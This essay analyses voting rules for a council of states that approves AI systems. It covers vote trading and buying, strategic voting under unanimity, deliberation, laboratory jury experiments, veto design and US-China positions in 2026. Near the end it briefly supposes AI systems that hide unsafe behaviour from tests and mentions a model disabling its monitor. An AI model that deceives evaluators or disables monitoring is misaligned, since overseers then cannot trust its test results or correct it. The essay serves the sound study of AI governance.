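Distrust can distort the result of a vote even when no state wants a system to fail. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) studies voters who don't know who will benefit from a policy. If some voters know more than others, a voter can take other people's support as a sign that the benefits will go to those supporters. A majority may then vote against a policy that its own preferences and information favour.

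Suppose nine states are voting on a new system that they all agree is safe, and approval takes five votes. Approval would bring five of the states contracts worth 10 each and cost the other four 8 each. Each future winner has a one in five chance of finding out before the vote, and the losers never find out. A state that has heard nothing has an even chance of being a winner, so approval is worth +1 to it on average. But its vote matters only if exactly four others have voted yes. If those four already know they will win, only one contract remains for the five states that have heard nothing. Each of the five then has a one in five chance of getting it, and approval is worth −4.4 to each on average. The states that have heard nothing therefore vote no. The council will almost never approve the system, although approval would leave the nine states better off by 18 in total.

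This result comes from what Ali and colleagues call "adverse correlation", in which others' support goes together with bad prospects for oneself. It runs against Cohen's idea that voters should treat one another's beliefs as evidence. A rival's yes vote may be a reason to think both that a system is safer and that the rival will get most of the benefit. A government that cares mainly about its relative position could become less willing to approve as the other votes grew more favourable. Deciding before the vote who gets access and contracts would remove this source of suspicion.

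### Trading votes and buying them

So far the states have only voted, but governments also make deals, such as logrolling, in which they trade votes on different questions. Suppose three states vote on two training runs. State A gains 5 from the first run and loses 2 from the second, while State B loses 2 from the first and gains 5 from the second. State C loses from both. Each run would fail two to one, so A and B agree to support each other's run. Both runs pass, and A and B each gain 3 overall.

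Whether this is a good outcome depends on how much State C loses. If C loses only 1 from each run, the three states together gain 4, as Buchanan and Tullock hoped. If C loses 6 from each run, the three states together lose 6, and C has a reason to look for trades of its own. If all three pairs made deals like this over six different runs, every state would gain 3 twice and lose 12 once, leaving all of them worse off than if nobody had traded. William Riker and Steven Brams proved in 1973 that vote trading can leave every voter worse off, and called this the paradox of vote trading. It is a particular worry with AI because the harm from an unsafe system falls heavily on states outside the deal.

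In issue linkage, states trade concessions on different issues. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in 1979 that linking two issues can make an agreement possible without cash payments when each issue, settled alone, would leave one side worse off. In the example with a 95% chance of safety, approval reduces the follower's payoff by 3.55. If the leader grants the follower export licences that are worth 4 to it and reduce the leader's payoff by only 1, both come out ahead. The deal may be reasonable, but other states can no longer learn anything about the follower's evidence from its yes vote.

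Buying votes outright looks expensive at first. Suppose a council of one leader and eight followers decides by simple majority, and all nine agree that a system is 95% likely to be safe. The leader needs four votes besides its own. If it has to compensate each of those four followers for a loss of 3.55, it will pay 14.2, nearly three times the 5 it hopes to gain.

Ernesto Dal Bó found a much cheaper way in "Bribing Voters" (2007). The leader promises 4 to any follower whose yes vote turns out to be pivotal, and 0.01 to any follower whose yes vote turns out not to matter. Each follower then considers its position:

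1. If exactly four other states vote yes, its own vote decides. A yes brings a payment of 4 and a loss of 3.55, which beats voting no.
2. If five or more others vote yes, the system passes anyway, so it may as well vote yes and collect 0.01.
3. If three or fewer others vote yes, the system fails anyway, and a yes again brings 0.01.

Voting yes is best in every case, so all eight followers accept and the vote is nine to nothing. No single vote would have changed the result. The leader pays 0.08 in total and gains 5, while the followers together lose about 28. The followers would all have been better off if they had all refused, but none could gain by refusing alone.

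The trick works only if the leader can see how each state voted and the followers believe a promise that the leader might regret. If exactly four followers accepted, the leader would owe 16 for a gain of 5. The followers could also defeat the trick with a binding agreement to vote no. It fails under unanimity, because every yes vote is then pivotal and the leader would have to pay all eight followers in full. Requiring eight votes out of nine would not prevent the trick, because after a unanimous yes vote any one state could switch without changing the result.

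A state that wants to prevent approval can make the same offer in reverse, promising to pay for pivotal no votes. If approval must be unanimous, it doesn't need to pay anyone, because it can block approval with its own vote.

### What bargaining has in its favour

An honest count gives the same weight to a state that gains 10 as to one that gains 1, so it can block approvals that would benefit everyone if the winners compensated the losers. Suppose the leader and its eight followers agree that a system has a 98% chance of being safe. Approval is worth +8 to the leader and −0.82 to each follower, for a total of about +1.4. The eight followers want to refuse because 98% is below their threshold of 98.9%. If the leader gave each follower chips or access worth 0.9, every state would gain. Voting alone can't produce this outcome because ballots don't record how much each state stands to gain or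 lose.

Bargaining can also keep states in the agreement. A leading state that gives up an expected gain of 5 each time the council refuses a system will weigh that loss against the benefits of membership, including the restraint of its rivals. If it leaves, its companies can train what they like without a vote. So a deal that makes the council somewhat less accurate may still make the world safer than an accurate council without its most important member. This is the best argument for letting national interests influence the vote, and Forethought and MIRI both rely on similar reasoning when they give the strongest states the most power.

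But states need an honest estimate to bargain well. A follower that accepts 4 for its vote when the chance of safety is 95% has made a sensible deal. If the real chance is 80%, the follower loses 17.2 from approval, and even the leader loses 10. States that trade their votes on the estimate lose the information they need to judge such a deal. They can bargain more safely by keeping the estimate out of the deal and negotiating over the risk limit, the distribution of benefits and the terms of membership. Even then, countries outside the council would share the danger with no one to bargain for them.

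### Where the United States and China stood in 2026

Neither government has published figures for L or G, but what they said and did in 2026 gives a rough idea of both. Analysts told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that out-of-control AI would threaten both countries, though they disagreed about how likely it was. They also said that both governments see AI as central to economic and military competition. In the model's terms, L is high for both states, and most of the conflict comes from G.

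The American president, Donald Trump, has stressed AI's benefits more than its risks. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, ABC News reported. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he also said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it.

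Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported one word of that sentence differently. In its *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), Trump opposes "globalist" regulation. The difference matters because a government could reject strict rules at home and abroad, or only rules made by international bodies. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also describes him as opposing global regulation. On either wording, Trump would not welcome a council with power over American training runs. This is a different problem from a low approval threshold, since a state with a low threshold might still join and vote.

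China's president, Xi Jinping, has sounded more cautious. At the September summit in Washington he said that AI development should always stay "under human control", as ABC News reported, and he repeated the theme in Shenzhen. But he also called AI and the digital economy engines of growth there, urged wider use of AI in industry, and offered $20 million for APEC cooperation in digital technology and other areas, according to IANS. A government would call for human control if it feared losing control of AI, but also if it was behind and wanted the country in the lead to slow down. Xi's statements are consistent with either motive, and China may have both.

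Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has openly linked safety talks to bargaining position. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said in May that he didn't think the United States and China would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He expected to build American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November he argued American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On that view, a refusal that let Chinese companies catch up would itself be a safety risk, which would lower the American threshold.

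Actions are better evidence of rivalry than speeches. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence. He added, Reuters reported, that China had ordered few because it was trying to develop its own. Both governments are evidently willing to give up something to depend less on the other or to hold it back. This shows that relative position matters to them, but it does not show how much risk they would accept for it.

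The two countries have also discussed AI alongside other business. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their officials talked about it in September during consultations on economic and trade issues. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Washington summit then produced the AI incident channel, a Board of Trade and steps on military crisis communications. The board is to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Discussing these subjects together would make issue linkage easy, but subjects can share an agenda simply because the same leaders are meeting, and nothing in these accounts indicates that either side gave up something on trade in return for something on AI.

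The United States and China show some signs of a common interest. Reuters reported that Bessent said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that competition would not affect this. Such a rule applies equally to both sides and does little to reduce either side's lead. Agreeing to approve a particular company's training run is harder, because the benefits go mainly to one country.

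Each government's interest would also change with the system being voted on. China might want to block an American developer's system, and the United States might want to block a Chinese developer's. In a council where both have a veto, neither country's systems would then pass, however good the evidence. The obvious way out is a trade in which each approves the other's system.

The evidence would still matter in a swap. Suppose each country gains 10 from its own safe system, loses 5 from its rival's, and loses 90 from either system if it proves unsafe. If the two systems are equally likely to be safe and their harms add up, the swap is worthwhile only when that probability is above 97.3%, compared with 90% for a country running its own system alone. So even two governments that were purely bargaining would want to know how well the other had tested its system. The new dialogue might help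 a little with that. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but he also warned that "our interests will not always coincide". Even if they shared methods, each country would still have to rely on the other's account of the results.

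## Choosing the required majority when states vote strategically

States that share the same aims and would never sell a vote may still vote against their own evidence. A vote affects the outcome only when it is pivotal, and a state that assumes its vote is pivotal can infer something about what the other states saw.

### Voting against the evidence in good faith

Suppose all nine states in the invented council have an approval threshold of 0.9, so each wants approval once the odds of safety exceed 9 to 1. Approval takes all nine votes. One state's tests come back "looks unsafe". If the others vote honestly, this state's vote changes the result only when all eight of them have voted yes, so it should vote as if they have. Eight favourable signals against one unfavourable signal give odds of about 377 to 1 that the system is safe, so the state should treat its own result as a fluke and vote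 yes. It can work this out without seeing any other ballot.

*Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that the problem is general. Most earlier proofs of Condorcet's theorem had assumed that people would vote sincerely. In the paper's model, sincere voting by everyone is not an equilibrium, even though all the voters want the same outcome, because at least one voter could do better by changing only its own vote.

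A sincere vote can also differ from an honest one. In this council, even a state that sees "looks safe" puts the chance of safety at 70%, which is below its threshold. If it alone decided, it would refuse whichever signal it saw, so nine sincere states would forbid every system.

Pivotal reasoning can change votes under simple majority too. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, give the example of a vote on restrictions during an epidemic. Each voter sees a warning 90% of the time if the risk is high and 60% of the time if it is low. One vote decides the outcome only if the others split evenly, which is very unlikely if the risk is high. Suppose there are nine voters, who initially consider high and low risk equally likely. A voter who has seen a warning and assumes that the other eight split four to four should put the chance of high risk at about 3%,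 so she votes against the restrictions despite the warning. Safety tests that often raise false alarms would have the same effect on a council.

### What unanimity does to the nine-state council

If every state with an unfavourable signal voted yes, a yes vote would carry no information, so no state would have a reason to defer to the others. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, worked out the equilibrium between these extremes for juries. In the council's equilibrium, states that see "looks safe" vote yes, and states that see "looks unsafe" vote yes with some probability *a*. The value of *a* follows in three steps.

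1. Each state votes yes on a safe system with probability 0.7 + 0.3a, and on an unsafe one with probability 0.3 + 0.7a.
2. Eight yes votes multiply the odds of safety by the ratio of these two probabilities, raised to the eighth power. The state's own "looks unsafe" multiplies them by 3/7.
3. A state will sometimes vote yes and sometimes no only if it is indifferent between them, so the resulting odds must equal 9 to 1:

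> (3/7) × [(0.7 + 0.3a) / (0.3 + 0.7a)]^8 = 9

The ratio in the brackets must therefore be the eighth root of 21, or about 1.46, which gives a = 0.36. A state whose signal looks unsafe votes yes 36% of the time. This figure could come from governments randomizing their votes or from some of them habitually going along with the rest.

Each state now votes yes on an unsafe system 55% of the time, so all nine do so about 0.5% of the time, up from 0.002% with honest votes. Under unanimity, the states still refuse 85% of safe systems, down from 96% with honest votes. A unanimous yes gives odds of only 31 to 1 that the system is safe, compared with about 2,050 to 1 if all nine votes were honest.

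Adding members doesn't restore the protection. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that a larger jury may be more likely than a smaller one to convict an innocent defendant. In the council, the rate of false approvals rises from 0.41% with five members to 0.48% with nine. As membership grows further, that rate approaches 0.49% and the rate of false refusals approaches 90%.

States that care less about false approvals fare worse. If every state considered both mistakes equally bad, its threshold would be 0.5, and a state with an unfavourable signal would vote yes 77% of the time under unanimity. The council would approve 20% of unsafe systems and refuse 48% of safe ones. Under simple majority both figures would be 9.9%, so unanimity makes both mistakes more common in this case.

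### Matching the requirement to the threshold

With six of nine votes required and a threshold of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, honest voting is an equilibrium. If the other eight states vote honestly, a state's vote decides the outcome only when exactly five of them vote yes. If its own signal is "looks safe", six signals are favourable and three are not, so the odds that alignment is adequate are 12.7 to 1 and it wants approval. If its signal is "looks unsafe", the split is five to four, so the odds are 2.3 to 1 and it wants refusal.

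The next table compares honest votes with the equilibrium in which all nine states, with a threshold of 0.9, follow the same strategy.

| Yes votes required | False approval, honest | False approval, strategic | False refusal, honest | False refusal, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 9.9% | 3.5% | 9.9% | 41% |
| Six | 2.5% | 2.5% | 27% | 27% |
| Seven | 0.4% | 0.67% | 54% | 51% |
| Eight | 0.04% | 0.70% | 80% | 68% |
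| Nine | 0.002% | 0.48% | 96% | 85% |

Under simple majority, states err toward caution. A pivotal state that sees "looks safe" puts the odds that alignment is adequate at only 2.3 to 1, so it sometimes votes no. When more than six votes are required, states err toward approval. Raising the requirement from seven votes to eight makes false refusals much more common and false approvals slightly more common. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* highlights this effect in criminal trials, where people who most want to avoid convicting the innocent would naturally raise the number of votes needed to convict.

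Six is also the requirement that makes the best use of honest votes at this threshold, because a pivotal state that shares the council's standard faces the same borderline case that the requirement was chosen to settle. At a competence of 0.7, honest voting is an equilibrium with five votes required if the states' common threshold is between 30% and 70%, with six if it is between 70% and 92.7%, with seven up to 98.6%, with eight up to 99.7% and with nine up to 99.95%. Requiring eight votes, the number needed for a 1% risk limit, would therefore also keep votes honest if the states shared that limit. Requiring unanimity as a precaution would give honest members a reason to vote yes against their evidence, unless they wanted at least a 99.7% chance of safety.

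No single required majority suits states with different thresholds. In the earlier example, the leader's threshold was 90% and the follower's was about 98.9%. Suppose the other states vote honestly. If six votes are required, a follower that sees "looks safe" should still vote no, because the chance of safety when its vote is decisive is only 92.7%. If eight are required, a leader that sees "looks unsafe" should vote yes, because that chance is 98.6%.

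The effect of a consensus rule also changes as a council grows. At a threshold of 0.9, unanimity supports honest voting among three or four states. With only two, as in MIRI's initial Executive Council, even two favourable signals give just an 84% chance of safety, which is below the threshold, so both states would refuse everything. With five or more, a state with an unfavourable signal defers to the others. If a treaty keeps its consensus rule as it admits new members, its states could therefore go from refusing everything to deferring to one another without any change to its text.

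### When strategic voting helps

In the unanimity example, strategic voting reduces expected losses more than honest voting does. A threshold of 0.9 implies that a false approval is nine times as bad as a false refusal. With that weighting, honest voting would reduce expected losses by only 4% compared with a permanent ban, because the council would approve almost nothing. The strategic equilibrium would reduce them by 10%.

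McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, proved that voters with common interests always have an equilibrium at least as good as sincere voting. The same argument covers honest voting. Some combination of voting plans gives the group its best expected result. If one state could gain by changing its plan, every other state would gain too, since they all want the same thing, and the original combination would not have been the best. So the best combination is an equilibrium.

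Governments might not find this equilibrium. Under unanimity, the council does better if five states agree to vote yes whatever they see and the other four vote honestly. False approvals then happen 0.8% of the time and false refusals 76%, and expected losses are 17% below those of a ban. No state could improve on this alone, but five governments would have to tell their own safety institutes that the results will never affect their vote. There is also an equilibrium in which all nine states always vote no, since one yes vote can't change the outcome. McLennan's theorem does not rule out states ending up there.

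A state that knows very little may do best to abstain, because of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer called the "swing voter's curse" in a 1996 paper. Suppose seven states each have a 70% chance of judging correctly, two have no useful evidence, and the council decides by simple majority. If the two abstain, the council is right 87% of the time. If they vote at random, it is right 84% of the time. Their votes can change the result only when the other seven split four to three. In those cases the four are right 70% of the time, so the two uninformed states overturn more good decisions than bad ones.

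Joseph McMurray's *Aggregating Information by Voting* (2013) examines the choice between voting and abstaining when voters differ in expertise. Better information makes a voter more willing to vote and the other voters more willing to abstain. Participation in equilibrium is optimal, even though the non-voters' evidence goes unused. The level of expertise that justifies voting can be low enough that a voter with below-average expertise may still be right to vote. Meir and Ghalme, in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025), study people who abstain because voting takes effort. That effort matters less to a government that has already paid for a safety assessment.

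Whether abstention works depends on how the treaty words its requirement. If approval takes six yes votes out of nine members, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The council could instead require yes votes to outnumber no votes by three. This is the same rule when all nine members vote. With two abstentions, it allows approval by five votes to two, which is as strong evidence as six to three.

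### Letting states talk first

So far we have assumed that states vote without first talking to each other, which is unrealistic for juries and even more so for governments. Peter Coughlan defended unanimity on these grounds in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000). He extended Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model to include communication before the vote and the possibility of a mistrial.

If all nine states have a threshold of 0.9, discussion solves the problem. Each state reports its signal, and they all vote yes if at least six signals are favourable. No state gains by lying, because the others use its report as it would want them to. The council then approves 2.5% of unsafe systems and refuses 27% of safe ones, even though the rule still requires unanimity.

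Coughlan found that this works only when the members' aims are close. In the council, every state must want approval at the same number of favourable signals. Thresholds of 0.75 and 0.92 are compatible because both call for six. The leader's and follower's thresholds are incompatible because the leader wants approval after six and the follower only after eight. Under unanimity the follower can insist on eight. The leader's report then matters only if exactly seven of the other states report "looks safe". If the leader's own signal is unfavourable, that makes seven favourable signals out of nine, which is more than the six it needs, so it has a reason to report "looks safe" anyway. The followers can foresee this, so they discount the leader's report.

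Mistrials also make honest voting attractive again. Suppose the council needs unanimity to refuse a system as well as to approve it, and any other result sends the system back for new tests. A state's vote then matters only if the other eight all vote yes or all vote no. If the state sees "looks unsafe", the second case is more than twice as likely, and voting yes in that case would only force a needless round of tests. But nine independent states with a competence of 0.7 would agree only about 4% of the time, so without discussion the council would nearly always be retesting.

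Disagreement about aims discourages candour more under unanimity than under other rules. David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen, in "Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules" (2006), showed that members can be fully candid under unanimity only if they all know that their preferences are identical. Every other rule permits full candour whenever unanimity does, and majority rule can permit it even when members are somewhat unsure what the others want.

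The difference arises because the most cautious member always decides under unanimity, so every less cautious member knows that hiding bad news will help. Under simple majority, a member somewhere in the middle decides. A state that doesn't know whether this member is more or less cautious than itself risks pushing the decision the wrong way if it slants its report. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought," although supporters of unanimous juries often argue that the rule forces people to listen to one another.

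Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv proved in "Deliberative Voting" (2007) that once members can talk freely, all voting rules short of unanimity allow the same set of equilibrium outcomes. If nine states agree in discussion that the system should go ahead and all vote yes, no single state can reverse the result under a requirement of five, six, seven or eight votes, because eight yes votes would remain. Under unanimity one state can reverse it, which is why that rule is the exception. The theorem is only about which outcomes are possible, so a council could still reach different outcomes under different rules, or ignore the discussion altogether.

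### A poll before the binding vote

Han and colleagues propose a simple form of discussion. Everyone votes in a poll, the council publishes the totals, and then everyone votes again, with only the second vote counting. In their model, some voters follow the evidence and others are partisans. They show that, in a large class of cases, a single round of majority voting has no equilibrium in which similar voters behave alike and nobody randomises.

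With two rounds, there is a strategy that people could plausibly follow. Voters who care about the fact vote honestly in the first-round poll, then vote in the second round for whichever option the poll totals favour by their own standard. As the electorate grows, this strategy comes closer to being an equilibrium, even against groups that coordinate, and it almost always produces the informed majority decision. Han and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium of this kind leads to that decision with high probability, so voters would not need to settle on a particular one.

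A poll could help the nine-state council deal with partisans. Suppose three states always vote for approval and the other six have a threshold of 0.9. The six know there are three partisans, so they subtract three yes votes from the poll and approve in the second round only if at least five of their own six signals were favourable. Even under simple majority, this reduces false approvals to 1.1%, from 58% when the six vote honestly in a single round. But the six also refuse 58% of safe systems, because six signals are not much evidence.

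The theorems are about very large electorates, where the poll almost reveals the fact and differences in thresholds stop mattering. A poll of nine signals reveals much less. The leader and the follower would still disagree after 28% of honest polls, so the leader would have the same reason to misreport in the poll as in a discussion. Han and colleagues tested the scheme with language models as voters. When signals were biased towards one answer, models built for step-by-step reasoning reached the informed majority decision more often with two rounds than with one. These models don't answer to a government, so this is mainly evidence that the strategy is easy to work out.

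States may also coordinate their votes as a bloc. In *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) study two groups that want opposite outcomes given the same fact. They calculate the largest coalition that majority voting can withstand while still producing the decision the majority would make if it knew the fact. Whichever way the fact turns out, that decision must keep more than half the expected votes after the coalition switches its votes. This limit on coalition size stays above zero even when the two groups are almost equal, so a bare majority can prevail if its opponents can't organise widely. Better private evidence generally raises the limit. These results, too, are about large electorates, and states are unusually good at forming blocs. In a council of nine, an alliance of four controls 44% of the votes.

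### What people did in the laboratory

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran an early test in "An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules" (2000). They put people in groups of three or six, gave each person a signal that was right 70% of the time, and required either a majority or unanimity to choose the answer that stood for conviction. In some sessions, they held a straw poll before the vote. Under unanimity without a poll, people whose signal pointed to innocence often voted to convict. They did so 36% of the time in groups of three, slightly more than the 31% the theory predicted, and 48% of the time in groups of six, well below the predicted 65%. Contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

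In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) used a design that closely matches the invented council. They ran 48 sessions at the University of Bonn in 2012, each with 18 people split into groups of nine. A computer picked a blue or a red jar with equal probability and showed each person one ball from it. In the main setting, 70% of the balls matched the jar's colour. Everyone in a group earned more if it named the right jar. Red was the default, like refusal in an adequacy vote, and under unanimity a single vote for red kept it.

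In the second half of each session, after people had time to learn, groups made the wrong choice 38.3% of the time under unanimity and 12.3% under simple majority. The predicted rates were 34.0% and 9.9%. Almost all the extra errors under unanimity were failures to choose blue when most of the balls were blue. When five of the nine people had drawn a blue ball, the group chose blue only about 4% of the time. When most had drawn red, the group almost never chose blue by mistake, although theory predicted it would do so fairly often.

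On average, people who drew a red ball blocked blue 47% of the time, about twice the predicted 23%, but about 31% of participants always blocked after a red ball and 41% never did. Bouton and colleagues suggest that people may have specialised, or that some followed their signal while others tried to compensate. The second explanation resembles the equilibrium in which five states always vote yes, although the participants did not arrange it.

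For an adequacy vote, these experiments suggest that unanimity is less likely to cause false approvals than the theory implies, because enough people vote no when their own signal is bad. They also suggest that unanimity would block safe systems even more often than the theory implies. But participants in Bonn lost equally from either mistake, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about people who fear one mistake much more than the other.

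Another experiment, *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011), varied whether group members could talk before voting, whether their interests were common or conflicting, and whether the group decided by simple majority, two thirds or unanimity. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different outcomes, in the directions the theory predicted. With discussion, these differences shrank considerably and decisions improved under every rule. In their public messages, people mostly revealed what they had seen. They were more candid than pure self-interest would suggest, but they were strangers with only a few dollars at stake.

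### Separating a no vote from a veto

Bouton and colleagues also tested a rule that lets each member vote for a proposal, vote against it or veto it. The proposal passes if a majority votes for it and nobody vetoes. Members can then report bad news by voting against the proposal without single-handedly blocking it, which they can't do under plain unanimity.

In the main setting, groups with this rule made mistakes 12.7% of the time, about a third as often as under unanimity and not significantly more often than under simple majority. People voted with their signals about as often as under simple majority, and fewer than 2% of their votes were vetoes.

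The nine-state council could approve a system only if at least six states vote yes and none vetoes. A state that sees "looks unsafe" should then vote no but not veto. A veto changes the result only if at least six of the other eight states have voted yes, and in that case the chance that the system is safe is at least 92.7%, above the 90% threshold. The error rates are therefore the same as under a six-vote rule with honest voting. Compared with unanimity under strategic voting, the council approves 2.5% of unsafe systems instead of 0.5%, but refuses 27% of safe ones instead of 85%. A partisan for refusal can block approval under either rule, so the veto gives it no more power than unanimity does.

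International bodies already use both designs. Bouton and colleagues report that unanimity is required in NATO, in the South American trade bloc Mercosur, and on most sensitive subjects in the European Council, while the UN Security Council lets members dissent without vetoing. The European Union allows "constructive abstention" in foreign and security policy, which lets a government decline to support a decision without blocking it. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2015), the same three economists recommended unanimity with constructive abstention for other bodies whose members insist on a veto.

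The names of the options may affect how people use them. A "no" vote expresses ordinary dissent under the veto rule, but it blocks the proposal under constructive abstention, where dissenters must abstain instead. The two rules are mathematically the same, but Bouton and colleagues predicted that people who vote by the usual meaning of "no" would block too often under constructive abstention. A council that wants members to report doubts freely should probably keep "no" for doubts and give the veto a separate name.

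### When one warning should be enough

Unanimity does well if bad signals are rare but highly reliable. In a second setting, Bouton and colleagues filled the blue jar with 99% blue balls and the red jar with 30% red balls, so a single red ball was strong evidence for the red jar. Groups were wrong 29.3% of the time under simple majority, 10.0% under unanimity, and 13.3% with the veto option. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

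In some safety tests, an unfavourable report may be much stronger evidence than a favourable one. Suppose each of nine states has a 30% chance of finding a concealed fault in an unsafe system and only a 1% chance of reporting one in a safe system. Nine clean reports raise the chance that the system is safe to about 96%, but if one state reports a fault, the chance is only 35%. If approval requires a 90% chance of safety, the vote should therefore have to be unanimous, and a state that found a fault has no reason to defer to the others. Honest voting would then approve 4% of unsafe systems and refuse 9% of safe ones. Before a council sets the required majority, it should consider what a typical unfavourable report consists of, because a recording of a model disabling its monitor should have more power to block approval than a disappointing score.

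*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026) extends this idea to evidence that comes in degrees. If approval takes *k* votes and all states use the same cutoff, the system passes exactly when the *k*th most reassuring signal is above that cutoff. The council therefore makes the decision that the state with that signal would make if it knew it was pivotal. If six votes are required, the outcome depends on the sixth most reassuring signal, and under unanimity it depends on the most worrying one.

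They then consider a council that admits another member and either keeps the number of required votes the same or raises it by one. Either change may make the deciding signal more or less informative, depending on how strong the evidence tends to be at the high and low ends. They prove that the two changes can't both reduce accuracy everywhere, and that one of them does so only for a special family of signals. As a council grows without limit, a proportional requirement such as two thirds eventually reveals the fact under mild conditions, while unanimity does so only if worrying signals can be arbitrarily strong. In the nine-state council, one "looks unsafe" signal can do no more than multiply the odds by 3/7, so unanimity keeps producing mistakes however many states join.

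For a council of fixed size, neighbouring requirements can rarely be ranked in this way. For example, neither a six-vote nor a seven-vote requirement is more informative for every purpose, so the choice still depends on the cost ratio.

### From juries to governments

Pivotal reasoning depends on a state trusting the other states' votes as independent evidence, which governments would often have reason not to do. In the earlier example in which one unsafe system in five hides its behaviour, a state that sees "looks unsafe" while the other eight vote yes should put the chance of safety at about 67%. If the states' errors were independent, the figure would be 99.7%. With a threshold of 0.9 for voting yes, the state should therefore still vote no. Shared blind spots make a unanimous council less reliable, but they also give a lone dissenter more reason to keep voting no.

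Governments also answer to people who see only how they voted. Suppose a state would gain 10 from a safe system and lose 90 from an unsafe one. Its tests suggest the system is unsafe, approval needs all nine votes, and the other states vote honestly. If it votes yes anyway, its expected gain is only about 0.17, because the other eight all vote yes less than 2% of the time. A minister would risk more embarrassment than that by approving a system that the country's own institute had called unsafe. Such political risks may keep votes closer to the evidence than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts. But a small favour from a powerful ally that wants a yes vote could also outweigh 0.17.

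The results on discussion are harder to apply to states. Jurors and laboratory participants can describe everything they saw, and they are unlikely to meet again. A state may be unable to explain its doubts without exposing intelligence sources or a developer's secrets, and it will face the same governments in other negotiations. Those repeated dealings could make governments more careful about their reputation for honesty, or more reluctant to contradict an ally in public. None of the experiments tested either possibility.

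The biggest gap is the assumption of common aims. McLennan's theorem requires common aims, Coughlan's result requires similar ones, and unanimity allows full candour only when all voters know their aims are identical. The stakes of the United States and China in each other's systems differ far more than these results allow. For a council that includes both, the strongest argument is against plain unanimity. If the major powers will not join without a veto, a rule requiring six or eight votes, with a veto separate from an ordinary no vote, would give them one and still let the other states report bad news. However, no vote requirement can make the leader and the follower want the same number of votes.

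## Making honest assessment the better choice

Suppose one of the nine states wants a system refused whether or not its alignment is adequate. Under any rule that approves a system once it has enough yes votes, a yes from this state can only make approval more likely, so it votes no however its tests went. Changing the required majority or the weights of the votes won't alter this. A more unusual rule could give a state with a fixed preference a reason to be honest. If a council of two approved a system whenever both members gave the same answer, a state that always wanted approval would do best to report its test result honestly, because that result is its best clue to what an honest partner will say. But the council would also approve systems that both members called unsafe.

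The two remaining ways to deal with a partisan are to change what it gets from each outcome or to give its vote to somebody else. The leader and the follower are easier to deal with because both care whether alignment is adequate. They slant their reports mainly when the evidence falls between their thresholds, so a modest reward for honesty might be enough.

### Scoring forecasts against events

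A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

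Suppose a state believes there is a 60% chance that a system will get through its first year without an incident, but reports 90% to help it pass. Its expected penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.33:

> reporting 0.6: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24
>
> reporting 0.9: 0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33

The difference, 0.09, is the square of the exaggeration (0.3²), and the same is true for any belief.

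Whether 0.09 is enough depends on how much the state has at stake. Suppose approval is worth $10 billion to this state whatever the truth turns out to be, and the exaggeration raises the chance of approval by five percentage points. The exaggeration is then worth $500 million, so each full point of Brier penalty would have to cost the state about $5.6 billion to cancel the gain. Even then the state wouldn't report honestly. The penalty grows with the square of the gap, so small exaggerations cost very little. If every extra point of exaggeration helps approval equally, the state does best by going halfway and reporting 75%. To hold the exaggeration to one percentage point, the council would have to charge $83 billion per point of penalty, more than eight times what approval is worth to the state.

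The problem is worse near a 1% risk limit. A state that believes the risk is 2% but reports 0.9% adds only 0.00012 points to its expected penalty, or about $700,000 at $5.6 billion per point.

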